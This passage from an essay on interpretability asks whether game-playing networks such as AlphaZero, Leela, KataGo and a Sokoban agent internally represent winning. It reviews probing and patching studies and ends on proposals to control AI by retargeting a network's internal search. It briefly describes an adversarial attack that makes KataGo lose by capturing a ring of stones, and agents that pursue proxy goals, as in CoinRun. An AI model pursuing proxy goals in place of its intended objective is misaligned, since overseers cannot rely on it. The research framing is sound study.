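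Perfect play is also a slightly different standard from the one in AlphaZero's loss function, which trains the value head to predict actual results. In the Connect Four games, players won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver classed as lost, because their opponents made mistakes. The value head can therefore be right to predict a fair chance of winning even when a perfect opponent would win.

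### Giving up points for a safer win

Gwern pointed out that Go programs play safely when ahead and take risks when behind. Two examples show why this behaviour fits a program that follows its chance of winning better than one that follows the margin.

Suppose a program is ahead and has two possible moves (the numbers are invented). An ambitious move wins by 20 points in 90 games out of 100 and loses by 10 in the rest, for an average margin of +17. A quiet move wins by only 2 points in 99 games out of 100 and loses by 10 in the remaining game, for an average margin of about +1.9. A program that maximises its average margin chooses the ambitious move, and one that maximises its chance of winning chooses the quiet move.

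Now suppose the program is behind. A solid move always loses by 3 points, while a risky invasion wins by 5 points in 15% of games and loses by 30 in the rest. The invasion loses by about 25 points on average, so only the program that maximises its chance of winning should try it.

A network could also play this way without estimating its chance of winning if it learned the heuristic "play safe when ahead," as many human players do. A better test would use positions where the quiet-looking move is the riskier one. It would leave out positions where every move wins almost certainly, because a program may choose arbitrarily among them, like the Hex agent that delayed its wins.

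Strong Go programs normally play with a search that averages predicted results, so a preference for safe wins is expected from their design. This preference shows that the value head's predictions respond to risk, but not that the policy head follows those predictions. Testing the policy head would require running it on such positions without the search.

### A bad estimate or a missing goal

KataGo's losses have two possible explanations. It may choose moves by its chance of winning but estimate that chance badly when the position contains a ring of stones. Or it may never have learned to aim for winning, only for something that usually accompanies it, such as having groups whose shape is normally safe.

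The value head's output favours the first explanation. Wang and colleagues found that in the games KataGo lost, it typically predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game. The prediction often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring. Ignoring a threat to the ring makes sense for a program that tries to win and wrongly predicts that the ring is safe. With more search, KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately and lost to the attacker less often, as one would expect if its moves depended on those evaluations.

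Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that were identical except for one stone, which broke the circle. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few grids of them differed sharply at layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same grids in a similar way. This suggests a particular fault in how the network processes circles, though they didn't work out what those grids compute.

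The CoinRun agent repeatedly reached the end of the level, a clear outcome that it achieved instead of getting the coin. KataGo achieves nothing comparable when it loses the ring, since it loses the stones, the territory and the game together. A bad estimate is therefore the more likely explanation for KataGo's failure. But the network might instead prefer groups that look safe by some faulty standard, which would also lead it to leave the ring undefended.

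More tests can rule out particular proxies, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun, but even a complete record of a system's behaviour may not show whether it represents its end goal. For example, a program could play Chomp on a 9×9 board by checking whether each legal move would let the opponent force a win, then choosing one that wouldn't, if one exists. The board has fewer than 50,000 possible positions, so someone could run the program on all of them and store its moves in a table. A second program that only looks up moves in this table would always play the same moves as the first.

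No behavioural test could tell these programs apart, but only the first calculates who is winning as it plays. To find out which program was running, a researcher would have to look at what it computes between receiving the position and choosing the move.

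## Probing the network for a win-probability variable

If a chess network estimates who will win before it chooses a move, that estimate has to be somewhere in its activations, where a probe might detect it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for well over a hundred human chess concepts. They didn't probe for the result of the game, but a researcher could do so with much the same procedure.

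### Fitting and checking a probe

The researcher first collects positions, perhaps 100,000 of them, and labels each with the quantity the probe should read. Some labels can be computed exactly from the board, such as the 172 yes-or-no chess concepts in *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study that compares probes of the network Maia-2 as it imitates different skill levels. The result of a game is a noisier label, because a player can win from a position one day and lose from it the next. The result also depends on who is playing, so the games should ideally come from the network itself. All positions from one game share a result, so they should all go into the same set, either training or test.

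Next, the researcher runs the network on every position and records the activations after each layer. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 layers in its trunk, with 16,384 activations each. For each layer, the researcher fits a separate linear probe,

*ŷ* = **w**ᵀ**z** + *b*

where **z** is the list of activations, **w** a list of weights, *b* a constant and *ŷ* the predicted result. The fitting minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. A probe this simple can't learn to judge chess positions by itself.

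The probe then predicts the results of positions it has not seen. Jenner and colleagues, who probed Leela for future moves, trained on 70 per cent of their puzzles and tested on the other 30. The usual score for a numerical prediction is

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the actual result and *ȳ* the average result. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

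Three comparisons help to interpret the score:

- **The raw board.** The researcher fits the same kind of probe to the network's input. A network can't add information about a position, since it computes everything from the board, but it can put the information into a form that a simple probe can read. An improvement over the raw board is a sign that it has done so.
- **An untrained network.** Even layers with random weights produce thousands of new combinations of the inputs, and some of these may help a probe by luck.
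- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher gives each game a random result and fits the probe again. It should now score about zero on new games. A higher score suggests that positions from the same game have ended up in both sets.

For another comparison in Hex, Lovering and colleagues moved every cell of the board to a different place, always in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in the game.

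The score still needs a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares it with a floor, which is the best score possible from a few simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input. The useful number is how much of the gap the probe covers:

*U* = (*r*²_probe − *r*²_floor) / (*r*²_ceiling − *r*²_floor)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the test positions have an expected result of +0.6 and half of −0.6, and that no game is drawn. Even a perfect estimate would then score only 0.36, because a player at +0.6 still loses one game in five. A probe that scores 0.33 covers 75 per cent of the gap between material alone and this ceiling if material scores 0.24, but only 25 per cent if material scores 0.32. For real chess positions nobody knows the ceiling exactly, and estimating it too low makes the network look better than it is. Garg applied the method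 to four influential studies of language models and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their results, while others held up.

### The value head's training target

In AlphaZero, a probe for the expected result is almost certain to succeed in the last layers of the trunk. Training requires the value head to output this quantity, but the head does little computation. It reduces the trunk's 16,384 activations to 64 numbers, expands these to 256, and combines them into one. The trunk's last layers must therefore already contain a nearly finished estimate, and a probe that finds it mostly repeats what the value head does.

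A probe of the policy head's own layers would be more informative, because nothing in training rewards those layers for predicting the result accurately. They might still contain an estimate of the result only because they received it from the trunk. A cleaner test would be to train a second network on only the policy term of the loss. If a probe could predict the expected result more accurately from that network than from known proxies, the network would have learned the estimate without ever having to output it.

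It also matters which estimate a probe looks for. The expected result of the current position is a single number that doesn't depend on which move the player is considering, so a network can't use it to pick the best move. A network that chooses by expected result needs an estimate for each candidate move, or at least some way of comparing them.

Sandmann and colleagues report one sign that Leela's policy and value heads rely on some of the same information. The value head gives an average win probability of 21.6 per cent in a set of puzzles where the policy head misses the winning move, and 63.0 per cent in puzzles that the policy head solves. A shared estimate of winning would explain this, but so would two heads that separately use the same heuristics.

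### Winning or only material?

A researcher can check whether a win-probability probe uses more than material and king safety by testing it on pairs of positions with the same material balance and king-safety score, where White won from one position and lost from the other. The probe gets a pair right if it predicts a better result for White in the position White won. A probe that depends only on material and king safety would give both positions the same prediction, so it could do no better than guess.

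The numbers in this table are invented. The first column of results shows the share of ordinary games in which the probe correctly predicts the winner, and the second shows its success rate on 200 matched pairs.

| What the probe reads | Ordinary games | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Material and king safety only | 80% | 50% |
| Activations of network A | 81% | 52% |
| Activations of network B | 84% | 71% |

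On ordinary games, the probes for the two networks are almost equally accurate. On the matched pairs, network A's probe is right 104 times out of 200, and random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time. Network B's probe is right 142 times, which is far too many to be luck, so network B's activations must contain some information about the result besides the two matched features.

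A probe that distinguishes winning from losing positions when material is equal could be relying on another proxy, such as passed pawns or piece mobility. The researcher can match on those too, but suitable pairs become rarer with every feature added. Sound sacrifices are a harder test, because a probe that relies only on material will get nearly all of them wrong. The researcher should also fit the probe on matched pairs, taken from games not used in the test. A probe fitted on ordinary positions may rely on material because that is the easiest way to lower its error, and so miss a better variable in the same activations.

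A probe that passes these checks is evidence that, in positions like the ones tested, a particular layer's activations contain information about who will win that a linear model can read, beyond what the raw board and the matched proxies provide. It doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues likewise caution that their own probes measure only correlation, and that a network may contain another quantity closely correlated with the one a probe was trained to read.

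A failed probe is also inconclusive. For instance, a network might have a separate marker on each square for a queen that is open to capture there. A probe with few nonzero weights would cover only the most common squares and miss the rest.

### What McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies along the way. They used about 100,000 positions from human games to fit probes to every layer of many of these copies. Many of the concepts they probed for came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, the 2016 version. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw board and trained others to predict random targets.

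| Concept | Where the probe could read it | When in training |
|---|---|---|
| One side's piece counts | Every layer, and the raw board | Throughout |
| Difference in piece counts | Better in deeper layers | Only after some training |
| Stockfish's total score | *r*² above 0.75 after 10 layers | From 64,000 steps, after a rise that began at about 16,000 |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Better and better through the whole trunk | In the trained network |
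| Stockfish's scores for material, imbalance and threats | Best in an early layer, then much worse | In well-trained networks |

The impressive result for Stockfish's total score is weak evidence that the network represents winning, because the score is a sum of proxies. A network that worked like the counting player would pass this test easily.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the probe was more favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The difference was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before applying its scoring formula, so the formula can ignore the coming capture. AlphaZero's activations apparently reflected the coming capture, which made them closer to the likely result than the formula's score. But a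 network that counted the material left after obvious captures would produce the same errors.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the drop in later layers occurs because the network uses Stockfish-like scores for material and threats as intermediate steps, then either discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. We would expect this if the network combined proxies into an estimate of the result. However, the simple difference in piece counts became easier to read in deeper layers, so the network doesn't discard all information about material.

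That finding also weakens the comparison with the raw board. An ordinary linear model can calculate the difference in piece counts exactly from the board by giving each piece a weight, but the penalty on the probes' weights stopped them from using enough of the input to do so. Some of a trained network's advantage over the raw board may therefore come from gathering the same information into fewer numbers.

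McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction and predicted the value head's output from human concepts, using the formula

*v̂* = tanh(**w**ᵀ**c** + *b*)

where **c** is a list of concept scores. This is the counting player's conversion, with weights fitted to the value head's output. When **c** contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the values that chess books give the pieces, after about 128,000 steps. With six of Stockfish's broader scores, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

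The games show a similar order. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, compared samples of games between different copies before he saw these measurements. He judged that the copy from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that the one from 32,000 steps underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices. The copy from 128,000 steps was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, and sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

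The value head thus seems to track a crude proxy at first and the actual result more closely later, as its loss would encourage. But the weights only show how its output varies with the concepts, not how the network computes that output.

### Near wins and distant plans in Hex

Lovering and colleagues probed a Hex agent for nine patterns that players learn. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to join them. They made 2,500 boards for each pattern, in a short-term and a long-term version. In the short-term version, the pattern already connects to the edges of the board, so playing it correctly wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern is useful but doesn't decide the game by itself.

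Probes detected the long-term versions best in the middle layers and the short-term versions best in the final ones. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term patterns may take more layers to compute because they involve the whole board, or may sit near the output because they directly affect the choice of move. Another possible reason is that the probe was partly detecting who was about to win, which the late layers have to encode for the value head. The researchers made the boards without the pattern by moving its pieces elsewhere, which would often break the winning connection too.

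Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use each pattern to win, and found that its play improved before the probes did. The search also passed the tests before the policy head could pass them alone. This suggests that the search discovers the patterns and the network then learns them by imitating the search. The order is not clear-cut, though, because the correct moves had begun to stand out from the alternatives before the agent could pass the tests. They didn't check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a given board leads to a mistake on that board.

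### Concepts that nobody named in advance

A probe can only find what the researcher thinks to label. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's search. They wanted to find the instrumental goals of its plans, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. They assumed that these goals differ between plans, but that every plan has the same terminal goal, the best possible outcome.

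From a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and some worse lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction **v** in the activations, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ

at every depth *t*, where **z**⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and **z**⁻ₜ from a rejected one. If the plan was to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They kept a direction only if its example positions helped a weaker copy of AlphaZero to choose the same moves as the full version in new examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A test for novelty, based on whether AlphaZero's games explained the direction better than human games did, removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

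The researchers checked the method on known strategic themes by adding the resulting directions to the network's activations. AlphaZero's network then solved more puzzles on those themes, and the directions that had scored best on test positions helped most. So at least some of these directions affect which move the network picks. Four grandmasters also studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles based on the new concepts. Afterwards, the share of their moves that matched AlphaZero's on unseen puzzles rose by 6 to 42 percentage points, though each grandmaster saw at most 48 puzzles and the difficulty may have varied.

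Instrumental goals like these could exist in a network whether or not it represents winning, but the method might still help to find a representation of winning. The search prefers lines with higher values, so a direction that tracked the expected result for the player making the plan would satisfy the same inequalities. Researchers could therefore look for one direction that separates preferred from rejected lines in all kinds of position, whereas a direction for controlling space, for example, would separate them only in some. Because the search relies on the value head, researchers would again have to show that the direction was more than a copy of the value head's output.

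### A transformer and unfamiliar starting positions

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed the largest chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained. They looked for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Probe accuracy reached about 85 per cent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18.

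Lomasov and colleagues then tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent with their best method, and accuracy for the other concepts also fell. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers become alien to human thinking.

The first conclusion is plausible, because the network also plays much worse in Chess960, but a probe fitted to ordinary positions can fail on new ones even if the network still represents the concept. The evidence doesn't establish the second, because a network that uses control of the centre to choose a move need not afterwards keep it in a form that a probe can read. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar drop in probe accuracy in AlphaZero. None of the six concepts was the expected result of the game, so we can't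 tell from the fall in accuracy whether an estimate of the chance of winning replaced them.

### An agent that could recognise success

In 2021, DeepMind trained an agent in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with a huge variety of games. The agent saw images of its surroundings and received a goal, such as being near a particular object. It earned reward whenever the goal's conditions held, but the training program used the reward only to update the network, never as an input to it. During play, the agent therefore had to work out from the images whether it was succeeding.

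The researchers recorded activations from 30,000 episodes, grouped similar ones without labels, and checked how well the groups separated states that earned reward from states that didn't. Accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of state, passed their threshold of 80 per cent. Because the grouping ignored reward, this method has less opportunity than an ordinary probe to learn the distinction on its own rather than find it in the activations. The activations also reflected whether the conditions the agent was currently pursuing were met, but not whether the conditions for other ways of reaching the same goal were.

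This is evidence that a network can represent success without being given that information during play, though the agent's design encouraged it to do so. The network had outputs that predicted which conditions held and how much reward was to come. During training, a second value output received the latest reward, and a penalty pulled the two value outputs together. The finding also concerns whether the agent is succeeding now, whereas choosing actions by their outcomes requires predicting which action will lead to success.

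The agent's behaviour depended on the goal it received. When the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training, the agent did almost as well as one whose memory they had reset at that moment. But its designers had given it an input for the goal. AlphaZero's network has no such input, because it was trained only to win.

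## Looking for planning inside a single pass of the network

A network can use an estimate of who is winning to choose a move only if it connects each available move with the positions that move leads to. AlphaZero's search makes this connection, but when the policy head picks a move without search, any such connection has to be made inside the network. The network might do this by looking ahead, which means computing the consequences of future moves before choosing the present one.

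A network could represent its next few moves without estimating their result, so look-ahead doesn't imply that it chooses moves by their outcome. But if a network does look ahead, an estimate of the result would be most useful at the end of each line of moves it considers, so researchers know where to look for one.

### Future moves in Leela

Jenner and colleagues tested the T82 version of Leela for look-ahead. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

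The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. A network could solve many of these by recognising a familiar pattern, so they filtered the puzzles with a much smaller network of 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10 per cent or less and Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, which made the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

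For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made an altered version of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly affected the small network's output. These changes spoil the winning move in a way that simple heuristics tend to miss.

They then patched activations from the altered position into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. At layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the first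 move's landing square, averaged 0.55.

The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's square in the middle layers, and the first move's square in the late ones. The twelfth attention head in layer 12 seems to carry some of the information from the third move's square to the first move's. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information passes between them. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the weight that lets information pass from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so the information must have other routes too.

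Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of the network's 360 heads. If the third move puts a rook on a square, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers took puzzles with longer lines and blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the type of piece making that move. They left open the link to the square the piece would come from, so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

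Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It takes the first move's landing square *t*₁ from Leela's output and predicts the third move's landing square *t*₃:

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax_*y*((*U***h**_*y*)ᵀ(*V***h**_*t*₁) + *c*)

Here **h**_*y* is the list of 768 activations for square *y*, *U* and *V* are learned matrices that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and *c* is a constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12 the probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

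The 92 per cent applies only to nearly forced lines in puzzles that Leela solves, so it doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before the filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17 per cent, where the single attention weight mattered less than the head's other 4,095 weights combined.

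These experiments are good evidence that Leela uses information about its own later move when it chooses the present one, but they didn't find an evaluation step. Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. The experiment with the piece heads comes closest to finding an evaluation step. It suggests that the network computes what the third move would do, such as which squares a rook would attack, but it doesn't show that the network estimates who would win.

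### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer sequences of moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle, but patching the seventh move's had a small effect. A probe predicted the seventh move only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network. Cruz describes this as processing information up to seven moves ahead, counting the present move as the first.

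The effects depended on which moves landed on the same square. The third move's square mattered most when the first two moves shared a square, as in a sacrifice and recapture, and least when the second and third moves did. The fifth move's square showed the same pattern, with the third and fourth moves in place of the first and second. So Leela seems to reuse one mechanism at several depths, which is more general than learning each depth separately. The mechanism could still be a heuristic about what tends to follow a capture.

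The twelfth head in layer 12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and the seventeenth head in that layer mattered more in other lines. A network that compared lines by expected result would need to put checkmates and smaller advantages on one scale. Both heads could contribute to such a scale, but nobody has found one.

Cruz then looked for positions where Leela gave the first move of each of two lines a probability of at least 30 per cent, and gave fairly high probabilities to the two moves that followed. The two lines' squares couldn't overlap in a way that would confuse the results, and the best line couldn't end in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the square of one line's first move made Leela more likely to choose the other line, and patching the square of its third move often did the same.

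Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines, which is plausible because information about a later move in each line affected the choice between them. However, the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so making one move less likely makes the others more likely. A network that scored each move separately, by matching it to familiar patterns, would produce the same result. The twelfth head also moved information within each line but not between them. The groups of puzzles were also small, with 36 to 111 in each. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching, and they didn't identify a step that evaluates either line.

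### Reading ladders in Go

Leela Zero, the open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, connects a move with its distant consequences in a very different way. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly leaves a group of stones with one liberty and the defender extends the group. The chase zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones already lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. Whether to start the chase can therefore depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

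Leela Zero's largest network has 40 layers with 256 grids of activations, called channels, in each. It receives no special information about ladders. In 50 pairs of test positions, its policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 40 per cent when the path was clear and 3 per cent when a stone blocked it. Copying one channel, number 118, from the blocked position into the clear one in the first five layers (1,805 numbers) reproduced 80 per cent of this drop, measured in log probability. The next most important channel reproduced 16 per cent.

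Information can travel at most two points per layer in any direction, so the network detects the blocking stone almost as early as it could. The channel's activations stay nearly the same if someone moves one of the attacker's stones so that no ladder exists. The channel therefore seems to mark where a blocking stone would matter, and later layers must determine whether there is a ladder to block. Ladders can run in four directions, and the other three seem to have similar channels.

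The network predicts how a long chase would end, but the experiment provides no evidence that it represents the moves of the chase. A heuristic can replace look-ahead when a simple feature of the board determines the result. Channel 118 also does not evaluate the game as a whole, because a player can capture a group and still lose.

### Plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a type of network called DRC on this game in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means that the agent has no separate model of how its actions change the level and no built-in search. The best version of DRC has three layers, which run three times before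 each action and keep their activations from one action to the next. This gives it more time to plan than Leela has in a single pass.

After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99 per cent of the test levels. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96 per cent, and an agent designed to simulate future steps solved 84 per cent. DRC also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues defined planning by three behaviours: coping with new levels, learning from limited data and making good use of extra time. An agent could meet all three conditions without comparing outcomes, for example by applying heuristics that need several passes to finish.

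In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition, under which an agent plans only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The simplest probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. These did far better than probes given the level itself, and the directions they predicted usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate during the wait.

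Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and also added a direction for the first step of the long route. For comparison, they did the same with directions from random probes.

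| Layer changed | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, random probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The agent therefore follows the plan that the probes read. But the experiment doesn't show how the agent evaluates plans, because the researchers suppressed the short route at every step, so the agent couldn't choose freely. Their evidence for evaluation is a set of examples in which the agent abandons a blocked route or sends a box to a different target. They call this evidence suggestive, and they didn't identify any activations that score a plan.

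In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a DRC network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how the network builds its plan.

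They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold the plan. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Erasing the information these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3 per cent.

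The network begins by marking possible pushes next to the boxes and the targets. It then extends these paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so an alternative can grow. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of the negative activations by making them positive. This kept a failing path from being erased in 85 per cent of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 49 per cent for channels that hold the next few moves. They found similar structures in four other networks they trained separately.

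The network generates several paths, drops those that run into walls, and keeps the one with the strongest activations. This selection is the closest thing to an evaluation step in any of these studies. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser with a learned objective.

One of their experiments shows how limited this evaluation is. In training, each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so shorter paths earned more. They set up the activations for a path of length 13 and another of length 7, each with only two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer path, apparently because that path's activations reached the target more strongly. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network usually picks short paths because they connect sooner, but it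 doesn't represent a path's length as a number, so it doesn't compare the rewards the paths would bring.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an explicit objective. The path activations represent whether a box can reach a target, and the network uses them to choose between paths. But the end goal is to get every box onto a target, and a path that works for one box can block another. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Their findings are therefore better evidence that the network searches towards subgoals than that it compares how the whole level would end.

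### A good continuation and a choice between outcomes

Suppose that two networks both find the knight move to g6. The first has learned that this arrangement of pieces goes with a particular sequence: knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. It represents the whole sequence and plays the first move. The second network generates this line and two others, estimates their results as +1, +0.3 and −0.2, and plays the first move of the best line. (The numbers are invented.)

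A probe could read the rook's move to h4 from either network, and patching h4 could stop either from playing the knight move. Jenner and colleagues' main results therefore fit both networks. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the estimated result of a line without changing the moves in it. Only the second network has such an estimate, and if the one for the first line fell from +1 to −0.5, that network would switch to the line at +0.3.

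For Leela, the experiment could start from positions like Cruz's, with two plausible lines. The researcher would make pairs of positions in which the first three moves of one line are the same, but the line wins in one position and only draws in the other because of a small difference elsewhere on the board. The pairs would need to match in material and other known proxies. The researcher would then train a probe to predict the line's result from the activations on its squares, including for lines that Leela rejects.

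If the probe succeeded, the researcher would take only the part of the activations that the probe reads and copy it from one position to the other. The line's first move should then become more or less likely by roughly the amount that the change in result predicts, while a separate probe should still read the same third move. Recording each move's score before the softmax would keep a fall in one move's score from looking like a rise in another's. The same variable should also work for lines that end in checkmate, a winning endgame or a draw. If each kind of line needed its own variable, Leela would probably be using several heuristics.

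In Sokoban, a researcher could build levels with two equally quick routes to a target, one of which leaves another box stuck several pushes later. If the network evaluates the whole level, the activations for the bad route should weaken before the agent makes its first push, and restoring them should make the agent take that route. The trap has to be distant because the network may have learned rules against obvious mistakes, such as pushing a box into a corner.

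A similar test for Leela Zero would use positions where the ladder works but playing it out loses the game, because the opponent gets time to capture a larger group elsewhere. Channel 118 should stay the same, since nothing blocks the ladder's path. If the policy head still gives the ladder move a low probability, researchers could look in later layers for a variable that combines information about both fights. Such a variable could exist even in a network that was never trained to predict a game's result. One small Go network, trained only to predict human players' moves, developed activations that look like a map of the territory each side will own, which determines who wins.

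## Trying to change the goal by editing the network

If a network stores its goal in one place, as in Carlsmith's clean systems, editing that place should redirect the network without reducing its skill. Similarly, a car's navigation system finds a good route to any address because its map and route-finding don't depend on the address. A network that has learned only heuristics would be more like a driver who has memorised the turns from work to home and can't reach the airport by changing one of them.

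The editing test requires this kind of change, which is called retargeting. An edit can also change a network's behaviour without changing its goal. For example, Bush and colleagues edited a Sokoban agent so that it took a longer route to the same target.

### "Just retarget the search"

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed retargeting as a way to control AI systems. Researchers would find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They would then find the network's internal search process and rewire it, or set its input, so that it looks for ways to achieve what the concept represents.

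The plan assumes that the network has a usable concept of the desired target and that training has produced a general-purpose search that would work for many targets. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail and that someone would still have to choose the right target.

*The pointer resolution problem* (2024) objects that a network's concepts of the things people care about could be very fuzzy. This matters less in chess, where losing is exactly defined. The assumption about search is more doubtful, and commenters on Wentworth's post argued about it at length.

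One of them pointed out that search is slow compared with heuristics, so a trained network might consider only ten plans, and most of its skill might lie in generating them. Changing how it chooses among them would achieve little if all ten were ways to win. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts don't depend on the goal. In a maze, for example, a program can guide its search to any destination by the straight-line distance to it. The commenter answered that the shortcuts in a system with only one goal don't need to be general, so gradient descent would add ones that help only with that goal. The two came closer to agreement about a network that repeatedly calls its search on new subproblems. Its search would have to accept many targets, and researchers would change only the target of the outermost call.

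Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could serve any goal but whose fast ways of judging a position are useful only for winning. To make it maximize the number of pawns it ever has, someone would have to replace those methods and recompute its endgame tables, which list the results of positions with few pieces. This is a strong objection to retargeting as a general method. It also means that a failed attempt doesn't prove a network has no explicit goal, because Stockfish chooses moves by an explicit number and would still play badly if only its goal were changed to pawns.

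### The cheese maze

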